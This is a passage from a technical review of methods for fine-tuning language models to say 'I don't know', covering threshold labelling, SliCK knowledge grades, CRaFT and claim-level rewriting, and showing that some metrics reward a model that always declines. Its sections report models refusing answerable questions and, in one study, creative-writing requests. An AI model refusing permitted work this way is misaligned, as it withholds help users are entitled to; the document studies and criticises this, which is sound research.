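Ten samples per question allow ten possible thresholds. Cheng and colleagues built a dataset for each and fine-tuned the model on it. As the threshold rose, the trained models answered fewer questions correctly and declined more of those labelled unknown. The truthful rate kept rising, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold makes the model more truthful by helping it distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

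That conclusion depends on how the test questions are labeled. According to the paper, each threshold produces a different Idk dataset. The test file in OpenMOSS's code has the threshold in its name, so the test labels almost certainly changed along with the training labels.

If so, for a fixed set of responses, raising the threshold can increase the truthful rate but never lower it. A higher threshold can only move test questions from known to unknown, which turns some refusals from wrong to right and never the reverse. Correct answers count as truthful at any threshold.

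The 1,000 invented questions from the worked example show how large this effect can be. The table assumes the model declines exactly the questions labelled unknown. Under the fixed standard in the last column, a refusal counts as right only if the model's answer would have been wrong.

| Threshold | Truthful rate, labels move | Always declining, labels move | Truthful rate, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
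| 0.1 | 72.4% | 20% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 44% | 85.4% |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 68% | 77.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 80% | 67.6% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. When the labels change with the threshold, a threshold of 1.0 looks perfect, although the model answers only a fifth of the questions. Under the fixed standard, 0.5 is the best of the four thresholds, as expected when an error and a lost correct answer count equally.

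The fixed standard also changes the results for Cheng and colleagues' own models. If training changed only which questions the model answered, the fine-tuned model would score 62.2%, the DPO model 66.9% and best-of-ten 68.5%. The untrained model would still score 60.35%. Plain fine-tuning would then improve on the untrained model by about 2 points, compared with 14 on the published measure.

DPO also gave a higher truthful rate at the higher threshold. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the rate was 72.39% at a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% at 1.0. The gap shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.6 when each threshold uses its best $\alpha$. The score of a model that always declines probably rose much more. It went from about 40% to 55% if about 60% of the questions, roughly the share the untrained model gets right, reach a sampled accuracy of 0.5.

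Cheng and colleagues also report F1 scores for refusing and for answering. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For refusals, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions that the model declines. The refusal F1 rose with the threshold and the answer F1 fell. But these scores also depend on how many questions the threshold labels unknown. If that share is $u$, a model that always declines has a precision of $u$ and a recall of 1, so its refusal F1 is

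$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u}$$

which rises with $u$. At the 54.95% in the TriviaQA test set it is 71%, not far below the fine-tuned model's 77%.

The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence, because a correct answer counts the same whichever labels are used. The sweep shows that raising the threshold makes a model give fewer correct answers, but not that it makes the model better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

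### A model that always declines

A model that declines every question gets credit for every question labelled unknown, so its truthful rate is 54.95% on TriviaQA. Every trained model scores well above that, and the untrained model, which never declines, also scores higher.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, always declining scores higher than any of the models, which were all trained on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues labelled 3,610 of these questions with the same threshold of 1.0, and 75.35% came out unknown, so a model that always declined would score 75.35%.

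| Method | Correct | Declined, labelled unknown | Truthful rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 | 75.35 | 75.35 |
| Confidence level stated in the prompt | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| Best-of-ten | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| DPO | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Prompting only | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |

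Among the trained models, the more correct answers a model gives, the lower its truthful rate. The PPO model, trained with the same scoring model that best-of-ten uses, gives the most correct answers and has the lowest truthful rate of the five. The paper suggests that preference methods have lower truthful rates because they encourage the model to answer more questions.

Some of what the models learned carries over to Natural Questions, where the fine-tuned model declined 72% of the questions labelled unknown. But it answered the other 28%, which make up 21% of the whole set, and gave correct answers to only 16% of the set. Because so many questions are labelled unknown, mistakes on this group outnumber successes on the rest.

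Some of those labels are probably wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite more than 80% agreement between their text matching and human graders on Natural Questions, and about 90% on TriviaQA. Any correct answer that the matching misses can only raise the score for saying "I don't know."

Another test used 8,857 questions about artificial entities, which no model could know about, so a model that always declined would score 100%. The trained models scored between 93% and 99%, but prompting alone reached 92%, so this set leaves little room to show an effect of training.

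One remedy is to score known and unknown questions separately and average the results. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this for answerable and unanswerable questions:

$$\text{IDK score} = \frac{(100 - \text{IR}_{\text{ans}}) + \text{IR}_{\text{unans}}}{2}$$

where IR is the percentage of "I don't know" responses in each group. As with Yang and colleagues' honesty score, always declining and never declining both score 50. By this measure R-Tuning did poorly, because it also declined a very high share of the answerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) balances the test set itself, by discarding questions at random until the answerable and unanswerable ones are equal in number.

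On the TriviaQA labels, the averaged score is 70.7 for plain fine-tuning, 74.0 for DPO and 74.1 for best-of-ten. Averaging removes the reward for refusing to answer, but the score still depends on the threshold that separates known from unknown questions.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* objects more generally to measures that combine correct-answer and refusal rates, because they change with how often a model refuses. It proposes the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of being wrong. A model that always declines gains no advantage on this measure, since its refusals don't vary with its errors. In tests of 16 models on five datasets, the index stayed stable as refusal rates changed.

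### Larger models and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with larger Llama 2 chat models, each with its own labels. The table also shows the 7B model with the borrowed labels from the first section. The first four numbers in each row are percentages of all test questions.

| Model and source of labels | Correct | Declined, labelled unknown | Declined, labelled known | Wrong | Truthful rate | Accuracy on answered questions |
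|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, own | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 | 82.6 |
| 13B, own | 33.92 | 41.43 | 17.45 | 7.20 | 75.35 | 82.5 |
| 70B, own | 57.78 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 8.66 | 80.55 | 87.0 |
| 7B, Mistral's | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.00 | 84.7 |
| 7B, Baichuan2's | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.92 | 83.8 |

The 70B model's higher truthful rate is weak support for the paper's view that larger models are better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. A larger model gives more correct answers, and each one raises the truthful rate even if the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 71% of the 7B model's refusals were on questions labelled unknown, compared with 68% for the 70B model. The lower figure doesn't show that the 70B model chose worse, because it had fewer such questions to find.

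The researchers also chose the final version of the 70B model differently. For the smaller models, they kept the version that did best on the validation questions after ten passes over the data. The 70B version with the lowest validation loss wrongly declined many known questions, so they used the version from the last pass instead. The choice of when to stop training can therefore change how often a model declines.

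The 7B model declined 65% of the questions when trained with its own labels, 78% with Mistral's and 89% with Baichuan2's. The larger number of refusal targets in the other models' datasets would explain the increase. But if the model was answering only the questions it was surest about, its accuracy on those questions should also have risen, and it barely changed.

The earlier model of refusal can separate how often the language model refuses from how well it chooses which questions to refuse. It gives a correlation between refusals and errors of about 0.54 with the language model's own labels, 0.49 with Mistral's and 0.38 with Baichuan2's. If the correlation had stayed at 0.54, accuracy on answered questions would have risen to about 87% with Mistral's labels and 92% with Baichuan2's. Labels from other models therefore made the language model refuse more questions and choose less well which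 ones to refuse, and Baichuan2's labels worsened its choices more than Mistral's did.

### The share of refusals in the training data

Raising the threshold extends refusal targets to questions the model knows better and makes refusals a larger share of all targets. Cheng and colleagues observed that models decline more often as this share grows, but their sweep changed both the share and the kind of questions refused at once.

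The effect of the share follows from how fine-tuning works. Let $s$ be the share of refusal targets, and let $x$ stand for everything the model can use to tell one question from another. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the data perfectly has these odds of refusing:

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{P(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{unknown})}{P(x \mid \text{known})}$$

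The first factor depends only on the mix of targets, so it is the same for every question. The second is the evidence from the question itself.

Suppose 55% of the targets are refusals and the model has a 70% chance of refusing a certain question. If a developer discards refusal examples at random until they make up 25% of the data, the ratio of refusals to answers falls from 1.22 to 0.33, and the chance of refusing that question falls to 39%. With greedy decoding, the model would probably switch from declining to answering, even though no labels have changed.

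The share of refusals and the threshold are therefore separate controls. The threshold defines which questions count as unknown, and the share affects how much evidence the model needs before it declines a question. A developer could keep the ten-of-ten labels and recover some lost correct answers by training on fewer refusals. Where the refusals are placed still matters, as Kang and colleagues showed with their scattered refusals.

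Some later methods set the share of refusal examples separately from the threshold. *Drawing the Line* (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on a fixed total of 11,000 examples and varied only the proportion of known ones. The model's combined score for accuracy and refusal was highest when 75% of the examples were known. For preference training the best proportion was 50%, so the right mix seems to depend on the training method too. Zhu and colleagues choose the number of refusal examples in advance, without moving the threshold, and keep those whose effect on the model's weights is most similar to the average effect of the whole refusal set.

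*FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model that answers from retrieved documents and should decline when they don't contain enough information. Whether a question is answerable depends on the documents, so the share of unanswerable examples can change without changing what counts as unanswerable. The developers tried shares from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. A share of 22% gave the best trade-off, and above 26% the model declined many questions it had enough evidence to answer.

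Both fine-tuning results favour far fewer refusals than the 55% that the ten-of-ten rule produces on TriviaQA. That is a reason to doubt that a threshold produces a good training mix, but 22% and 25% aren't general recommendations, because the tasks differ and the best share of refusals depends on how heavily the score penalises errors.

For factual questions without images or documents, the two effects are harder to separate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the effect of individual training examples on abstention as still underexplored, and compares deleting examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. A direct test on the Idk dataset would train several models at each threshold, varying the share of refusals while keeping the total number of examples constant, and count correct and wrong answers on the same test questions.

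## Four grades of knowledge and what to train on each

A question that a model answers correctly three times in ten counts as known under Yang and colleagues' rule and unknown under Cheng and colleagues'. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and co-authors gave such questions separate grades within a four-grade scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They then measured what happens when a model trains on each grade.

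### How SliCK grades a question

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions. To get answers in the right form, they began each prompt with four solved questions of the same type. For example, a prompt asking for Ron Konopka's occupation first gives the occupations of four other people.

The choice of solved questions can change the answer even under greedy decoding. The researchers therefore wrote ten prompts for each question and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5 from each prompt. In the table, $g$ is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and $s$ is the share of the 160 sampled answers that are correct. The last column is calculated from the published counts for 81,700 training questions.

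| Grade | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | $g = 1$ | 24% |
| Maybe known | $0 < g < 1$ | 25% |
| Weakly known | $g = 0$ and $s > 0$ | 17% |
| Unknown | $g = 0$ and $s = 0$ | 34% |

The question of who founded Science of Mind is highly known because the model always gave the correct answer, Ernest Holmes. The capital of Toledo District is maybe known because the model gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, with some prompts and Belmopan with others. Scott McGrew's occupation is weakly known because the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the sampled answers but never among the greedy ones, which included "film director" and "actor". The location of Benedict is unknown because none of the 170 answers was the correct one, Hubbard County.

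The grades depend first on the greedy answers, so they don't correspond exactly to ranges of sampled accuracy. A question with a sampled accuracy of 0.4 is only weakly known if the greedy answer is wrong for every prompt, while one with a sampled accuracy of 0.1 is maybe known if the greedy answer is right for just one prompt.

Far fewer questions end up in the unknown grade than would fail a threshold of 0.1 with ten samples. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly each time will get at least one of ten independent samples right about 10% of the time, but at least one of 160 about 80% of the time. The extra answers make the unknown label more reliable. After fine-tuning on a single grade or on the natural mixture, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. That figure rose when the researchers used fewer than ten prompts.

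The grader accepted only exact matches with the reference answer. A check of 100 rejected answers found that 90 were wrong, while the other ten paraphrased the reference or gave a different level of detail. A highly known question can therefore be classed as maybe known because one greedy answer used different words.

### What learning unknown facts does to other answers

The main experiments fine-tuned the model on a fixed number of questions with their reference answers, and varied the share of unknown questions. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By the fiftieth pass, it could reproduce all the answers, known and unknown.

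The researchers then fitted a line to the test accuracy after each pass, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training questions, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown ones whose answers the model has learned to reproduce. Learning an unknown answer does about as much harm as learning a known answer does good. If half the training questions are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy of such a model fell by the same amount, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

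The harm also extended to seven types of question absent from training, though the coefficient was only −3.0. For example, training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded an organisation. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of giving ungrounded answers, the explanation that Kaplan and colleagues later disputed.

A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early. At peak accuracy, removing the unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, removing them raised accuracy substantially, and the gain was larger when the data had contained more of them. Dropping them is therefore a safe choice for accuracy, especially when one model has to learn several tasks that need different amounts of training.

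### The best answers to train on

The researchers trained separate models on 6,142 questions from each grade to test whether the best answers to train on are the ones the model knows most securely. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, measured at its peak in every column but the last.

| Training questions | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | All, after 50 passes |
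|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 41.8 |

Training on maybe known questions gave the best single-grade model. Compared with training on highly known questions, it raised accuracy on other maybe known questions by nearly 10 points and barely lowered accuracy on highly known ones. The natural mixture did equally well at its peak, so including some maybe known questions in the training data seems to be enough. With longer training, though, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the mixture and hardly changed with the maybe known set.

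The model trained on weakly known questions behaved more like one trained on unknown questions. After 50 passes, it got 73.5% of the highly known test questions right, down from 95.0% at its peak.

These results are a reason against a threshold of 1.0, which gives refusal targets to most maybe known questions and leaves mostly the most secure answers to train on. Kaplan and colleagues found another problem with training only on secure answers. They graded questions for a small Qwen 2.5 model with a similar version of SliCK. When they trained the model on highly known facts alone, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 15% to 4 or 5%. They suggest that the training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works only for well-learned ones. Neither experiment included refusals, so the size of the effect in abstention training is uncertain.

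### Dropping, refusing or flagging

Instead of training on an unknown question's answer alone, a developer can drop the question, which removes a source of errors. But the training data then has no examples of declining, so the model goes on answering everything. Replacing the answer with a refusal provides those examples. The developer can also keep the answer and mark it as doubtful, as R-Tuning does with "I am unsure", but this still trains the model on the unknown fact.

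*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* tested refusal targets on a training set that was half known and half unknown, replacing every unknown answer with "I don't know". Converted to shares of all test questions, the results were:

| Target for unknown questions | Stage of training | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Peak | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
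| "I don't know" | Peak | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Reference answer | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

At the peak, training on refusal targets avoided about five errors for each correct answer lost, compared with 1.3 if the model had declined at random. Dropping the unknown questions gives nearly the same accuracy at that stage as keeping their answers, so the comparison also applies to choosing between dropping and refusing. Refusing is better for any user who thinks an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

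The refusal targets also made long training less harmful. Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% from the peak to the fiftieth pass, while the model trained on reference answers got worse. Gekhman et al. concluded that relabelling could be the most promising of the remedies they tried, though they tested only one model.

The model refused more often than its labels justified. At the peak, it refused 41% of the test questions, although only 33% were unknown, so it refused at least 8% of all test questions despite some sign that it knew the answer. One likely reason is that half of the training targets were refusals, a larger share than the unknown questions in the test.

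Kaplan and colleagues offer a different choice for a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. In their method, self-distillation, the model first trains for one pass on known facts. The researchers save a copy, then train on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. The total that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

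where the first term is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty on the reference answers, the second is the added penalty for moving away from the copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The small Qwen model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, while its accuracy on other highly known facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words, also protected old facts, but it did so by preventing the model from learning new ones.

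Self-distillation makes it less risky to keep a reference answer in the training data. It doesn't teach the model to decline other questions it can't answer, so it replaces a refusal target only for facts the developer can supply.

### Which questions Llama 3 learned to refuse

Meta used refusal targets to train its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, citing Gekhman and his co-authors. To make the data, the developers took a passage from Llama 3's pretraining data and had the model write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from the model without showing it the passage. Llama 3 checked each answer against the passage for correctness and also judged whether the answer was informative.

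The model wrote a refusal when its answers were "consistently informative and incorrect across the generations". This rule is narrower than the stated purpose, which is to refuse questions the model is "unsure about". If the model gets some answers about Toledo District right and others wrong, it is unsure, but the rule doesn't call for a refusal. The rule also excludes questions the model already answers vaguely or evasively, presumably because there is no confident error to replace.

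Llama 3 was therefore trained to refuse roughly the same questions that SliCK's unknown grade or Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 would select. The match is approximate because the description of Llama 3's training doesn't give the number of samples or define "consistently". It also doesn't report separate results for this step, so we know that a large developer adopted a lenient rule but not how well the rule worked.

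Because the questions come from training passages, an unknown question is one about a fact that appeared in Llama 3's training data at least once but that the model couldn't reliably reproduce. Those are the questions it refuses. Using training passages also makes the method easy to run on a very large scale, since it doesn't require a collection of trivia questions. But wrong statements in the training text could produce wrong labels, so the developers added a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where such statements are common.

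### Long answers with a few unfamiliar claims

Most requests to an assistant call for more than a name or a date. A good paragraph about Paris might contain ten facts that a model has learned and two that it hasn't, and refusing the whole request would withhold the ten it knows. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels each claim in a training answer separately. Its first method, UNITcut, removes the unfamiliar claims and has another language model join the rest into a fluent answer. UNITref keeps the answer unchanged and adds a list of the doubtful claims at the end.

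Neither method samples answers. For each word or word piece $x$ in a claim $C$, the researchers look at the most probable alternatives that the model could have written there. A second model sorts these by whether they would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The claim's uncertainty is

$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{x \in C} \frac{P_{\text{same}}(x)}{P_{\text{same}}(x) + P_{\text{contradict}}(x)}$$

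Suppose the claim gives the population of Paris, and where the number appears, the model puts a probability of 0.3 on wordings with the same meaning and 0.5 on different numbers. That position contributes a factor of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, and if the other factors are close to 1, the uncertainty is about 0.6. Different wordings of the same fact don't add to the uncertainty if the second model sorts the alternatives correctly.

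The cut-off is the 75th percentile, so a quarter of all claims in the data count as unfamiliar. As with R-Tuning's median cut, the share it marks doesn't depend on how much a model knows. It was the same for both models that Wu and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

UNITcut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. When the models were trained on the full set of long expert-style answers, it raised the share of true claims in biographies from 50% to 71% for Llama and from 50% to 54% for Qwen. It also made answers less informative in all 16 Llama comparisons and 5 of the 16 Qwen comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o, which was told to ignore whether the answers were true.

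UNITref avoided that drawback, but its warnings were poor. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged, so flagging at random scores 50%. The scores in the main comparison ranged from 50.5% to 55.4%. A score of 54% could mean a model flags 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones, which would be little help to a reader deciding what to check.

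The trained models did better at predicting their own measured uncertainty, scoring 57% to 72%. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the measure, because a model can be certain of a false claim. Even with perfect knowledge of each claim's uncertainty and the best possible cut-off, the score for finding false claims rarely exceeded 65%. Flagging also leaves the errors in the text, and the share of true claims was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. For now, removing unfamiliar claims looks better supported than flagging them.

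### Keeping only what the model can recall

*Stick to What You Know* (August 2026) returns to sampling. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, breaks a training answer into claims and has a stronger model write five questions about each. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

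Two supporting answers out of ten can be enough for a claim to pass, but the limit on contradictions can make the rule strict. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, it passes only when at least three questions each get two right answers. Assuming independent answers, the model then needs an accuracy of about 0.7 for the claim to have an even chance of passing. If wrong answers are all off the subject and so never contradict the claim, an accuracy of about 0.17 is enough. Asking in several ways also catches claims that the model can recall only when the question gives the answer away.

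The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on answers from a public collection of human-written conversations, then asked it to write 500 biographies and describe 500 real-world entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table shows how many claims an automatic checker judged supported or unsupported. The unsupported counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Biographies: supported | Unsupported | Refusals | Entities: supported | Unsupported | Refusals |
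|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 |
| UNITcut | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 |

UNITcut helps almost any user because it removes many errors and hardly any correct claims. Recall Rewrite removes much more, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. For biographies, it avoids 1.7 more errors than UNITcut for each extra correct claim it loses. For the other entities, it avoids only 0.4 more, so it is worthwhile only if an error is at least about 2.7 times as bad as a correct claim is good.

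*Stick to What You Know* also tested FLAME, an earlier method that replaces the original training answers with the model's own answers, without checking them. This worked no better than training on the original answers. A model's own output is not necessarily safe to train on, which supports training only on the model's correct samples, as short-answer methods do.

To test whether the known claims themselves made the difference, the researchers made three training sets that differed only in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

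| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

With the same number of refusal targets, the trained model declined 214 biographies in one case and 4 in another. The content of the answers evidently can matter as much as the number of refusals. A plausible explanation is that unfamiliar claims in the answers make it harder for the model to learn to refuse unfamiliar material, because it sees such material both answered and refused. The answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, and the experiment used one model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

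Recall Rewrite refused half of the biographies, but this doesn't seem excessive, because almost all of those refusals concerned people about whom the model trained on the original answers had made things up. In the other set, it also declined to answer about some well-known entities. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions too, mostly requests for creative writing, so the refusals had spread to tasks where lack of a fact was hardly the problem.

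A separate benchmark, UnknownBench, mixes answerable questions with ones that rest on a false premise or an invented concept. In the part that inserts invented concepts into ordinary search questions, the model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with the original training answers. But it also refused 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24% (calculated from the published scores). Some of those refusals may be justified, since a small model will lack the answers to many answerable questions.

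In the paper, Recall Rewrite has the highest F1 score for refusals in all three parts of UnknownBench, at 69% to 70%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that always refused would score 67%. Accuracy is more informative here. Compared with training on the original answers, it rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points in two parts and fell by 1.8 in the third. Recall Rewrite may have made the model better at choosing which questions to refuse, but it mostly made the model refuse more often.

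### What the middle grades show

*Stick to What You Know* lists its two-way division of claims as a limitation, because a model may know something partly or only when the question is worded the right way. SliCK's results give an idea of how much such a division hides. The next table has calculated figures for the model trained on the natural mixture, showing how many correct answers it would lose and how many wrong answers it would avoid, per 100 test questions, if it declined to answer the questions in each grade.

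| Grade | Accuracy | Lost correct answers | Avoided errors | Avoided errors per lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.0% | 23.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Maybe known | 67.6% | 17.4 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Weakly known | 14.1% | 2.5 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Unknown | 1.8% | 0.6 | 32.4 | 55 |

The two middle grades, maybe known and weakly known, make up over 40% of the questions. If an error is as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should answer the maybe known questions and decline the weakly known ones. But a rule that requires only one correct answer labels both grades known, and a rule that requires every answer to be correct labels nearly all of both unknown. Under the first rule, weakly known questions would cause nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors, even if the trained model followed its labels perfectly.

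A single threshold somewhere in the middle of the sampled accuracy range could separate most of the questions to answer from those to refuse. Choosing which answers to train on is a separate decision, and the middle grades differ there too. Questions graded "maybe known" were the best to train on, while "weakly known" questions did harm when training went on too long.

Facts graded maybe known are also the easiest to damage. When Kaplan and colleagues taught their small Qwen model unknown facts in the ordinary way, its accuracy on highly known facts fell about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on maybe known facts fell about 21 points, from 64% to 43%. Larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Evaluating only on securely known questions would miss much of this loss, as would labeling a fact unknown when the model can sometimes recall it.

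The relabelling experiment with PaLM 2-S used refusal targets only for unknown questions, so it didn't test whether the model could also learn to decline weakly known ones. Training it to decline those too would probably prevent more errors, but it would also lose some correct answers and teach refusal on questions that can look much like the maybe known ones. Training could mark that difference with graded confidence phrases, as Yang and colleagues' targets do, or by leaving out the doubtful questions.

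## Handling the questions near the threshold

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in four samples out of ten and another in six. At a threshold of 0.5, the first gets a refusal target and the second keeps its answer, although the model may be unable to tell them apart.

The label hardly matters for these two questions because, as the worked example showed, answering or declining a question near the break-even point makes little difference to the score. Removing such questions from the training data is worthwhile only if training on their opposite targets also makes the model worse on other questions.

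*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* argues that they do, and calls the problem a static conflict. To measure it, the researchers represented each question by the model's activations in its last hidden layer. They then checked whether each unknown question had a known question very close to it:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{j \in K} \cos(r_i, r_j) > 0.97\Bigr]$$

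Here $U$ and $K$ are the unknown and known questions, and $r_i$ is the activation vector for question $i$. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The rate was substantial for several combinations of model and dataset when accuracy alone determined the labels.

Opposite targets could just as easily make a model answer too much as refuse too much. In these experiments, the training mix favours refusal because it has four refusals for every answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, 5,175 of the 14,042 MMLU training questions have an accuracy below 0.5. Drawing 4,000 refusals from those questions and 1,000 answers from the rest uses 77% of the unknown questions and 11% of the known ones. In a group of similar questions split evenly between known and unknown, refusals would then outnumber answers by about seven to one. As in the earlier example of minor actors' birthplaces,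 a model that couldn't tell these questions apart would probably refuse them all under greedy decoding.

Zhu and colleagues found further evidence that training a model to refuse some questions makes it more likely to refuse others. They used the model's gradients, which show how training on an example would change its weights, to estimate how much each refusal example would encourage refusals on other questions. Examples that more strongly encouraged the model to refuse MMLU questions it didn't know also tended to more strongly encourage it to refuse ones it did know, with a correlation of 0.886. They conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

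### CRaFT: measuring certainty as well as accuracy

The remedy proposed in October 2024 is called CRaFT. It measures how often a model is right and also how certain it is, meaning how much its answers agree. On open-ended questions, the accuracy is the sampled accuracy from ten answers at temperature 1, and the certainty is the average similarity between pairs of those answers:

$$\text{certainty}(q) = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 9}\sum_{j \neq k} \cos\bigl(E(y_j), E(y_k)\bigr)$$

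where $E(y)$ is a vector from a separate small model that places texts with similar meanings close together. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy is the model's probability for the correct option, as in GRAIT. For certainty, CRaFT uses the same entropy measure as R-Tuning-U, with the sign reversed and applied to the probabilities of the four options. This ranges from $-1.39$ when all four options are equally likely to 0 when the model is sure of one.

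The accuracy threshold is adjustable on both tasks, and the paper uses 0.5 when it counts questions with low accuracy. CRaFT ranks the questions on each side of this threshold by certainty, without a fixed certainty threshold. It keeps the most certain known questions with their reference answers, gives refusal targets to the least certain unknown ones, and drops the rest. The MMLU training set has 1,000 answers and 4,000 refusals, and the TriviaQA set has 2,000 answers and 8,000 refusals.

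The table shows how this would probably affect five open-ended questions, assuming for simplicity that identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0.

| Ten sampled answers | Accuracy | Certainty | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct | 1.0 | 1.00 | Keeps its answer |
| Six correct, four different errors | 0.6 | 0.33 | Dropped |
| Four correct, six different errors | 0.4 | 0.13 | Refusal or dropped |
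| Ten different errors | 0 | 0 | Refusal |
| The same error ten times | 0 | 1.00 | Dropped |

The last row shows a weakness of CRaFT, which provides few refusal targets for questions where the model repeats the same error every time, even though users are especially likely to believe those errors. Including these questions also has a drawback, because the model may not distinguish them from questions it reliably answers correctly.

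One reason to use certainty is that, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on which option is correct. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 60% and C a probability of 20% on two similar questions. If B is correct on one and C on the other, the accuracies are 0.6 and 0.2, but the certainty is the same. The paper gives a different reason, which is that certainty changes gradually with the model's activations, whereas accuracy can jump. This reason is weaker, because the probability of a given option also changes gradually.

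Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer a question whose target is still a refusal. CRaFT's rehearsal step is meant to find such questions in advance. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly, measures accuracy on the training questions again, and drops the unknown questions on which accuracy has risen. The real training then starts from the original model. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy rose on 69% of the unknown MMLU questions and 12% of the unknown TriviaQA questions, though some of the TriviaQA increases may be sampling luck. As written, the rule also drops questions whose accuracy hasn't changed. That would remove every question the model got wrong in all ten samples, since accuracy on those can't fall. According to a figure caption, CRaFT drops only questions with rising accuracy, which seems more likely to be the rule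 used.

### Fewer errors, but usually fewer correct answers

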